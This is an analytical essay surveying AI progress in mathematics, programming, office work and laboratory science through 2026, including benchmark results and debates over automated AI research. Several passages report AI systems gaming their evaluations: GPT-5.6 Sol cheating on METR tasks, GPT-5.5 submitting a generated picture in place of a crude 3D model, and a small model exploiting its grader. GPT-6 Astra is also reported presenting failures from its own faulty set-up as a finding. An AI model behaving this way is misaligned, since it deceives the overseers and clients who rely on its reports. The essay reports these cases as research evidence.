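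At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing the combined score to 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini guessed hundreds of candidates and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones.

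Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, which concern counting and arrangement. On past problems, AlphaProof scored 75.7% in number theory but 20.3% in combinatorics. The translation model correctly translated only a third of a sample of combinatorics problems on the first try, compared with 81.3% in algebra. AlphaProof may have had less good practice material in combinatorics.

### The same level without the tree search

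In July 2025, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They worked within the contestants' time limit and wrote their proofs in ordinary language rather than in the formal language Lean. The AlphaProof paper, published in a journal four months later, still described the olympiad as out of reach for language models.

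This level of mathematics therefore didn't require AlphaProof's special machinery. That fits Yudkowsky's prediction that later systems would cover more domains without becoming more complicated. But companies also train reasoning models by rewarding successful attempts, so this doesn't show that that training loop was unnecessary.

Without Lean, however, people had to mark the proofs. This is practical for six olympiad solutions but not for hundreds of research papers, so Lean was used again in 2026 to check proofs that general models had found.

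### From 10,000 agents to one prompt

Ord's *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* traces how quickly AI's results in mathematics became important. In early 2026, AI systems proved several minor conjectures. In May, one disproved the well-known unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI released ten more proofs in mathematics and computer science.

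In September OpenAI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI proved that, under the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, a smooth outside force can make a smooth flow develop infinite speeds. Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, says about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and used 130 billion tokens, which he compares to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, puts the computing cost at $15 million or more.

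Brown, who works on such systems at OpenAI, told Patel that many agents are less efficient than one agent thinking for longer, because none of them has the whole context. But one agent would take far too long. The agents also started from an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in recent years. Two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, dispute OpenAI's account of how much it owed to their work on the problem.

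A month later, OpenAI posted 722 papers with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It had given a model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt each. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 fully solved and had proved special cases of another 27%. An average result took about three hours of computation, which Leech et al. estimate very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000.

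### Did expensive reasoning become cheap?

$15 million is 15,000 to 150,000 times the cost of a typical October result, which at first sight looks like a huge cost jump. Patel suggested to Brown that using large amounts of inference compute shows what the basic models will be able to do a few years later. In this case, the gap might have been only a month.

But the comparison leaves out the cost of failed attempts. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost $100 to $1,000, the total was $400,000 to $4 million. That is about $1,700 to $17,000 for each of the 234 or so problems fully solved, which is still very cheap.

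The choice of problems also favours October. OpenAI chose the Navier–Stokes problem before it knew whether the agents could solve it. The 372 problems are the ones, out of about 4,000, on which a cheap attempt made progress, and the same attempt failed on the other 91%. Cheap progress on those problems doesn't show that the cost of solving one as hard as Navier–Stokes has fallen.

October's most important result also seems to have needed much more work. It concerned the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers. OpenAI says the result did not come from the standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more than three hours of computation.

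The 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents in September used an average of 13 million tokens each, which is within the estimated range for a single October result. The October model was therefore doing about as much thinking per result as one September agent, on problems that didn't need thousands of agents. The October model may also have been better, and OpenAI may have trained it on proofs from earlier runs, but the company published its prompts for only ten of the results. Testing both models on the same unsolved problems with the same fixed budget would show whether the October model was better.

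### The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP

The October result on the zeta function went part of the way towards the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The function's zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how evenly the primes are spread. Apart from some well-understood ones, all the zeros lie in a strip, and the hypothesis is that these all lie exactly on its centre line. OpenAI ruled out zeros in the outer eighth of the strip on each side, so the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would lower this bound to roughly √x. For x = 10^24, the two bounds are roughly 10^21 and 10^12.

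On November 20, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The work took about six weeks, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Williams' *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's on November 20.

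Claude and Alpöge's Riemann proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that it was correct, but a readable version took much longer. Another group rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The problem is an algebraic relative of the famous question of whether P equals NP. VP contains families of formulas that a computer can evaluate with relatively few additions and multiplications. The proofs show that the larger class VNP contains some that a computer can't evaluate with so few.

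Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement expresses the intended claim. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Lean's mathematical library already had an approved version. Anthropic acknowledged that only AI readers had compared its formal VP ≠ VNP statements with the informal claims. Of the October results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but no one had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems when Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14.

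### A working week of programming

Progress in programming shows up less in famous results than in the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays experienced professionals to do most of its test tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 10 hours and b is 0.7, the model completes 83% of one-hour tasks, 50% of ten-hour tasks and 17% of hundred-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they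 complete.

| METR's result published | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11, 71 or over 270 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

The last figure comes from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase per year. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she already thought this was much too low, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra,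 2026).

The measurements have become very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks METR was using at the time took people 16 hours or more. The November update added much longer tasks, so its figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steadily improving model could move through the two-to-30-minute range quickly and appear to make a sudden jump.

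### When a model cheats on the test

METR (2026) warned that its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated attempts in which the model cheated. R&D World reports that counting those attempts as failures, METR's usual rule, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

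Software tests check routine work well, but they can fail badly on long tasks, as Sol's cheating showed. METR caught the cheating partly because people reviewed suspicious runs by hand, which isn't practical during training.

Scores on well-defined tasks also overstate how much models can do in ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on METR's measurements. At an 80% success rate, the forecast time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This comparison challenges the forecasts but doesn't refute METR's results on its own tasks.

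A kind of self-play is also possible with code. One copy of a model can plant a bug in a working program for another copy to repair, and the program's tests check the repair. As the second copy improves, the first has to plant subtler bugs, so the problems get harder without anyone writing them. Researchers have tried such schemes with open models, but how much the schemes contribute to leading coding agents isn't publicly known.

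### How much of this is due to the loop?

AlphaProof is the only case with solid evidence of a distillation loop. Hubert and colleagues published the training method, and their results at a fixed amount of search show that the network itself improved. The 2026 results have several overlapping explanations.

| Result | Role of a distillation loop | Extra computation | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
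| AlphaProof at the 2024 olympiad | Documented | 2–3 days per problem | Translation into Lean |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Unclear | 10,000 agents for 88 hours | The underlying approach |
| Typical October paper | Unclear | About three hours | Choice of problem |
| Riemann hypothesis | Unclear | About six weeks of work | Guidance throughout |

Rapid progress of this kind may have reached mathematics and software, though the evidence is unclear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with the gains in both mathematics and programming. According to Cotra, time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, but have most recently doubled more than three times a year. This acceleration came as companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which fits that explanation.

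But over the same period, the companies also improved pretraining, let models reason for longer and gave them better tools. The Navier–Stokes result depended heavily on inference, and no one could have trusted 17 million lines of proof within a day without Lean. Testing models on a fixed budget before and after reinforcement learning would help to separate these causes, but no company has published such a test for the models behind the 2026 proofs.

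If reinforcement learning caused most of the acceleration, some of that acceleration may be temporary, because each further expansion of the training costs much more than the last.

### What proof leaves out

Ord argues that even fully automating proof would leave the most important parts of mathematics untouched. He ranks choosing questions and creating new fields above proof. Mathematicians once spent much of their time calculating. Machines took over calculation and then most of the manipulation of formulas, and mathematicians moved on to other work.

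Choosing which questions to work on matters because there are so many. A line of 100 symbols from an alphabet of 50 can take 50^100 forms, or about 10^170. A machine that could prove each true statement in a microsecond would still never reach the unit distance problem by going through them one by one. Good mathematicians find promising questions while considering very few of the bad ones.

Ord also uses bits to measure how much of a result comes from the question. If a theorem takes 200 bits to state, the yes-or-no question it answers already contained 199 of them. This argument is less convincing, because a pointless statement of the same length contains just as many bits. Counting bits doesn't measure the value of picking a question worth answering.

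Ord's strongest examples are new fields of mathematics. People could have invented probability theory in antiquity, and Euclid could have grasped the basic ideas of curved space and fractals in an afternoon, yet nobody conceived of them for another two thousand years. Ord saw very little evidence either way on whether AI can do such work. He pointed out that there is no good benchmark or automatic reward for it, but said AI might still learn it quickly.

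He published the essay in August 2026, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. Those results are far more impressive than the ones he had seen, but they don't refute his argument, because people had posed all of these questions decades or centuries earlier. In the closest thing to a test, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

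A possible reply to Ord is that a system may not need good taste if ideas are easy to generate and a checker can sort them. Patel makes this case in *Terence Tao*, though not in response to Ord, using the example of the astronomer Johannes Kepler. Kepler spent about 20 years trying relationships between the planets' orbits, including some based on musical harmony. One turned out to be a law of nature, and he could recognise it because he had Tycho Brahe's precise observations. Language models could try far more ideas than Kepler did. Patel has since asked what the speed of progress in mathematics implies for AI research.

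Tao, a leading mathematician, agreed that AI has made ideas very easy to generate, but thought the hard part is now judging them. Copernicus's theory that the planets go round the sun was at first less accurate than the older Earth-centred theory, so a checker that scored theories on accuracy would have rejected it. Whether an idea proves fruitful depends on what later scientists do with it, so Tao doubts that reinforcement learning can teach models this judgement the way it teaches them to solve well-defined problems.

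Developers could avoid the delay by training a model only on mathematics written before, say, 1950 and scoring its questions by what mathematicians later found worth studying. But this method would reward only questions that people went on to ask, and would give low scores to questions that open up a promising field nobody has thought of yet.

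## Has it reached laboratory science and office work?

In October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of a collection of real freelance projects to a professional standard, and the best agent completed 41.3% by November 2026. Agents are therefore improving quickly at office work too, though they still fail most realistic tasks. In laboratory science, some AI designs now work in physical tests, but experiments take days or weeks, which limits how often a training loop can repeat.

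### Real freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project includes a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. One job was to make a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another was to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. On average, the professionals took 28.9 hours and charged $633, though half the projects cost $200 or less.

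An agent gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. With the simpler question, the judges agreed 94.4% of the time.

The best agent in the first test was Manus, with 2.5%. The projects it completed were cheap ones, worth only 1.2% of the total fees. The judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' work, missing parts in 35.7% and damaged or unusable files in 17.6%. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

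Later scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and, for November, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Results published | Agent or model | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
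| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better models account for only part of the rise. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a computer with over 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. It also added a second agent as a critic, which inspected the work as a demanding client would. The first agent revised the work until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. This is amplification, and it improved the results. The model clearly mattered too, since Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same kind of critic.

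The index leaves out much of what makes office work difficult. The professional who did each job also supplied the brief, so the instructions contain everything the agent needs. The agent never has to clarify a vague request or remember a client's earlier preferences. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that require talking to the client or working in a team, and jobs whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking.

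The index includes projects that took people more than 100 hours, and agents did no worse on long projects than on short ones. METR's time horizons therefore don't carry over to this kind of work. An agent may take minutes to make digital art that would take a person hours, but fail to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

### An AI judge that accepts too much

Training AI on projects like these would require a checker that costs less than three human reviewers. The Center for AI Safety built an agent that opens both versions of the work and judges whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted the agent until it accepted about as much of the work from four older models as human reviewers did, then tried it on two newer models.

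| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by AI judge | Wrong share of the judge's acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | at least 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | at least 56% |

The last column assumes that the judge accepted everything people did. If the judge rejected some good work, the true share of wrong acceptances is higher. A developer who trained a model on the accepted work would mostly be using work that clients would reject.

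GPT-5.5's attempt at a bathroom design shows how a judge can be misled. Its 3D model was crude, so it used an image generator to make an attractive picture and submitted that as the finished view. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice, and agents still operate professional software badly.

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but ranking whole models is easier than comparing single attempts, because random errors average out over many projects. GRPO only compares attempts with one another, so it needs the judge to pick the better of several attempts at one project. If the faked picture wins that comparison, training makes faking more likely.

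### Law, finance and a research institute

GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic tasks from a wide range of occupations, compares models' work with that of industry experts. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 had matched the experts by February 2026, but the economic effects of AI were still muted. The same model completed 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index.

Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. The freelance projects, by contrast, require a complete product, often a visual one. A model can therefore match an expert on many parts of a job and still be unable to do the whole job. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for its later model GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

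Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, has a benchmark of realistic legal tasks for agents. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any of them in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. The two scores come from separately labelled versions of the benchmark, so changes to the test could explain some of the rise. Most of the rise may also have come well before November. A table of Anthropic's results, reproduced by the software company CodingFleet, already gives Fable 5 a score of 13.3% on the Legal Agent Benchmark, though the figures may not be comparable.

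A 16% completion rate doesn't measure how close the agent came on the other 84% of tasks. An agent with that rate is less useful to a law firm than it sounds, because a lawyer still has to check every document to find the good ones. The tasks are also separate, so they can't test whether an agent would learn a firm's habits over several months, as a new employee would.

GDPx, a benchmark from SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. The best model scored 12% when the benchmark came out on 1 November 2026. Later that month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2 in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. The legal and financial tasks were so hard that the researchers also gave partial credit to tell the models apart. In biology and cybersecurity, safety filters sometimes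 block the models from answering, so low scores there may reflect blocked answers as well as lack of ability.

For evidence from finance, Todd quotes Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds. In January 2026, Griffin called most AI output "garbage". Four months later, he said AI agents were doing in hours or days what had taken people with master's degrees and PhDs weeks or months. This is one executive's impression of his own firm, and it doesn't show how much of the change came from better models rather than better ways of using them.

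*RL turns smart models into useful products*, by the researcher Trevor Chow, describes a small experiment that isolates the effect of training. Chow wanted a program that fills in a company's financial figures as an analyst types. The model had to search a database for the right number, or return nothing if the sentence didn't need one. A few hours of reinforcement learning on one graphics chip raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, from 43% to 93%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 scored 80%. The test used companies, periods and types of figure that were not in the training data.

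Training also made the model faster, with 95% of answers arriving within 1.1 seconds instead of 2.6, so the improvement didn't come from longer reasoning. This is a jump in cost-efficiency on one narrow task. The project took little more than a week, much of it spent dealing with faulty infrastructure.

Grading caused problems even in this experiment. At one point the model learned to produce stray symbols until it ran out of turns. The program then recorded "No response", which the grader marked as correct whenever the sentence didn't need a figure. Every question had a known answer, so the experiment shows that the recipe works on a checkable financial task. A judgment about whether a company is a good investment is much harder to check.

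### Two thirds right, and still rejected

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The agents had to find background information and work out the house style from examples, so the test includes some of the vagueness that freelance briefs lack. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

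In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A person who didn't check the set-up might have believed this claim.

Hong and colleagues repeated the exercise in November with six models (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. The tasks come from one small research organisation, and the set changes as models improve. For example, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing solved tasks keeps the test difficult but hides some progress.

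An agent can score high on the parts of a task but low on the whole task. Suppose a task has ten requirements, the agent is equally likely to meet each one, and a client accepts the work only if it meets all ten.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a task has ten requirements and mistakes are independent, an agent that improves steadily from 80% to 95% on each requirement goes from completing about one task in nine to completing most of them. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the actual increase is less steep. Still, some of the rise on the Remote Labor Index could come from ordinary improvement that made many projects good enough for a client to accept.

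### When each round takes a week

OpenAI tested 322 proteins whose shapes GPT-6.2 had designed to attach to chosen targets, as many drugs do. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* that 35 of them (about 11%) attached. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch.

Such results show that AI designs can work in the physical world, but they aren't evidence of a distillation loop, in which the developers would train the model on the results, have it design another batch, and check whether more of those designs worked.

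A hit rate also depends on how much screening comes before the experiment. Suppose 1% of a model's designs would work, and a screening program keeps all of these plus 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 designs, 100 good ones and 495 bad ones would go to the laboratory, where 17% would succeed, compared with 1% without screening.

If a laboratory needs a week to make and test a batch, it can complete 52 rounds a year. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, each using fresh attempts from the latest version of the model. The table shows how long 10,400 rounds would take at different speeds.

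| Time per round | Rounds in a year | Time for 10,400 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 8,760 | 1.2 years |
| One day | 365 | 28 years |
| One week | 52 | 200 years |
| Three months | 4 | 2,600 years |

Laboratories are also limited by how few results they produce. At 322 tests a week, a laboratory would have about 16,700 results after a year, about as many as AlphaGo Zero got from 15 minutes of self-play. Matching AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games would take about 290 years. More equipment would help, but reaching that number within a year would require about 94,000 tests a week, which would cost $490 million in total at $100 a test. More equipment also wouldn't shorten each round, because the cells would take just as long to grow.

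Each test also provides little information if the result is only yes or no. A test that succeeds 11% of the time provides about half a bit, by the formula Ord applies to reinforcement learning. All 322 tests together would provide about 160 bits, roughly what a model gets from 53 tokens late in pretraining. Measuring how strongly each protein attaches would provide more information.

But a useful loop might not need thousands of rounds. OptProver's success rate on proofs more than doubled in two rounds. For a laboratory, 20 or 30 rounds might be enough if it tested large batches and learned as much as possible from each. Between rounds, the model could practise in a computer simulation, and the laboratory could test only the model's best designs. The simulation would then be the checker for most of the training. If the simulation is wrong about some kind of molecule, the model could spend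 a week learning to exploit the error before an experiment exposed it.

Physical experiments therefore allow a feedback loop, but a much slower one than in Go. Where a good simulation exists, progress could be fast until the model reaches the limits of the simulation's accuracy.

### Is other work only a couple of years behind?

Todd argues that sceptics mistake AI's weaker performance on hard-to-check tasks for slow improvement. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on these tasks. Some tasks are easier to check than others, so the usual training methods still work on the harder-to-check ones but take longer, and models also carry over some of what they learn from checkable work. He thinks four more years at the current pace would probably make AI superhuman at many of these tasks.

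Todd's evidence covers much more than law and finance. In one test, experts and models score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continued, the models would match the experts in the first half of 2028. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026. In a New York Times quiz, readers preferred AI writing to passages by famous authors more than half the time. Todd accepts that creative writing, conceptual reasoning and the ability to choose good research problems may be improving more slowly than other skills.

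Results on the Remote Labor Index fit his timetable. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best agent's completion rate rose from 2.5% of projects to about 41%, a roughly 27-fold increase in the odds of completing a project. Another 27-fold increase in the odds would bring the rate to 95% by the end of 2027. This extrapolation is rough, because the set-up changed during that period and the remaining projects may be the hardest.

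Some of Todd's other examples are weaker. Scoring an argument as an expert would is easier than coming up with a good one. Spending on legal software reflects the benefits firms hope for as well as those they get. Todd also reports that about a fifth of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, and that these bring in about a tenth of revenue. On average, then, they earn less than half as much as other books. Their success in the market may owe more to low production costs than to quality.

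A deeper problem is that every example comes from work that someone found a way to measure. Mazeika and colleagues left out teamwork, client contact and work whose results take a long time to appear, because these are hard to score. If progress is slowest in these areas, a search through benchmarks would not reveal that.

People in ordinary jobs often report much less change. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reader who uses AI at work every day objects that he sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel largely concedes the point, though he expects superintelligence by 2030. He says current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor.

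Company accounts also suggest that most large companies have not yet replaced much labour with AI. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports that the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo found flat profit margins outside the seven largest technology firms. Margins alone would be weak evidence, because competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers, but inflation-adjusted revenue per worker was flat as well.

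Both sides can be right, since Todd is describing how fast AI is improving and the others how well it performs now. The cost of failure helps explain why useful work lags behind test scores. A client might try an agent first, at $150 per project, and pay a professional the average fee of $633 whenever the agent fails. This saves money only if the agent succeeds more than 24% of the time (150 / 633). Fable 5, with a success rate of 15.8%, would have raised the average cost per project to $683. An agent with Fable 5.2's success rate would lower the average to $522, if running it also cost $150 per project.

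The real threshold is higher because someone has to inspect the work and the agent may succeed mostly on cheap projects. A client who can guess which projects suit the agent can benefit earlier. But the example shows how an agent could improve for years with little economic effect, then become worth using within a few months. So flat margins in October 2026 are compatible with Todd's forecast, although they don't support it.

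Todd's claim that AI is improving quickly at hard-to-check work holds up well for self-contained tasks with clear instructions. The evidence that the lag is only a couple of years is much weaker for jobs that depend on other people, unwritten rules and months of experience.

### What caused the improvement?

The results are modest evidence that the recipe transfers. In Chow's experiment, the same recipe worked on a new task after about a week of work, and Su and colleagues' training on law and economics exam questions also supports transfer. Epoch AI's finding that agents do better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones fits too, because checkers are easier to build for clearly defined tasks.

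If the closed-domain hypothesis is true, reinforcement learning should add little to freelance projects, which have no exact checker. The rise to 41.3% is evidence against that hypothesis, but it isn't decisive, because better pretraining, more inference compute and better tools could also have raised the score. Suppose the chance of such a rise is 70% under either skill transfer or recipe transfer, and 30% under the closed-domain hypothesis. Bayes' rule then changes the earlier illustrative probabilities from 20% to 26% for skill transfer, from 40% to 52% for recipe transfer, and from 40% to 22% for closed domains.

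The rise does nothing to separate skill transfer from recipe transfer, because companies rarely disclose which tasks they train on.

A rising score also cannot show that a distillation loop was responsible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The newer model scored higher in about half the time, so the gain did not come from working longer. A distillation loop would produce this result, but a better pretrained model or faster software could have produced it too.

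To separate these causes, a laboratory would have to take two copies of the same pretrained model, train only one on office tasks, and then compare how they perform with the same tools and budget.

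## Could AI research turn narrow gains into broad ones?

A model that was brilliant at AI research and poor at everything else could still lead to better AI lawyers. If it found a better way to train models, its developers could use that method to train the next model on legal work and everything else. This could work even if skill in one field never transferred to another.

How far the gains spread would depend on the discovery. Cheaper pretraining would help in every field that the pretraining text covers. A better version of GRPO would help mainly on tasks that have a checker, so developers would still need rubrics and simulated offices for other work. A method that let a model learn a job from a few weeks of experience, as a new employee does, would make many of those rubrics and simulations unnecessary.

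### Patel's argument

Early in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026).

Patel starts with mathematics. Two years earlier, he had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why models that knew so many fields made no discoveries by connecting them. In 2026, models made hundreds of such discoveries in mathematics, where they could check their work. Patel attributes these discoveries to the models' persistence and their ability to combine ideas from neighbouring fields.

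In his reply to Ord's essay, Patel argues that these strengths matter more in AI research than in mathematics. He says AI companies don't need deep questions or new fields. They want training recipes that work, whether or not anyone understands why, so he thinks working through thousands of plausible ideas would be enormously valuable to them.

His example is the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Many people had already noticed that "attention", its central component, was useful. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining what was already known.

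The argument also needs a checker, and pretraining has a very good one. Developers set aside some text, keep it out of training, and measure how well the model predicts it. The loss is

−(1/T) Σ log p,

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and T is the number of tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives 25% has a loss of 1.39. A program can calculate this exactly, with no grading model to fool and no expert to pay.

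Finally, Patel argues that better learning methods are useful far beyond the tasks they were developed for. Researchers built the transformer for translation, but it also works for writing text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, then applied the method elsewhere. He therefore expects automated AI research to produce as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

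The last step is weaker than it looks. Reasoning training did spread to other fields, but mostly as a method that developers had to apply again with new problems and new ways to check answers. If the next discovery works the same way, every field will still need its own practice material.

### Is the measure the hard part?

Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel answers in his follow-up episode, argues that he overlooks most of the work of building general AI, which is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Someone has to define a measure before a model can improve on it, and doing this well takes data, environments and costly repairs. Wu's objection is that saying AI will automate the data assumes this problem is already solved.

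Patel answers that in pretraining, loss is what developers are trying to improve, not a stand-in for progress. He also suggests measures that don't depend on any particular training method, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

These tests would be hard to game, but they are much less convenient than loss. The relativity test requires developers to pretrain a separate model on old text for every method they compare, and each final success or failure would provide at most one bit of information.

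Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan notes that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. A research system that judged its ideas by loss alone would have rated the two models about equally.

On data, Patel relies partly on his own experiment. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined training methods and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Much of the improvement in data came from better filtering, which AI researchers can do without being experts in law or medicine. Automated researchers could do it too, by training on different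 selections of text and keeping whichever worked best.

This supports Patel's view that better data doesn't always need specialists, but the experiment also supports Wu. Patel and Han trained their models on different data, so they couldn't use loss, the exact measure, to assess the improvement that mattered most. They used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, which gave noisier results. They also worked with small models and didn't test data written by AI.

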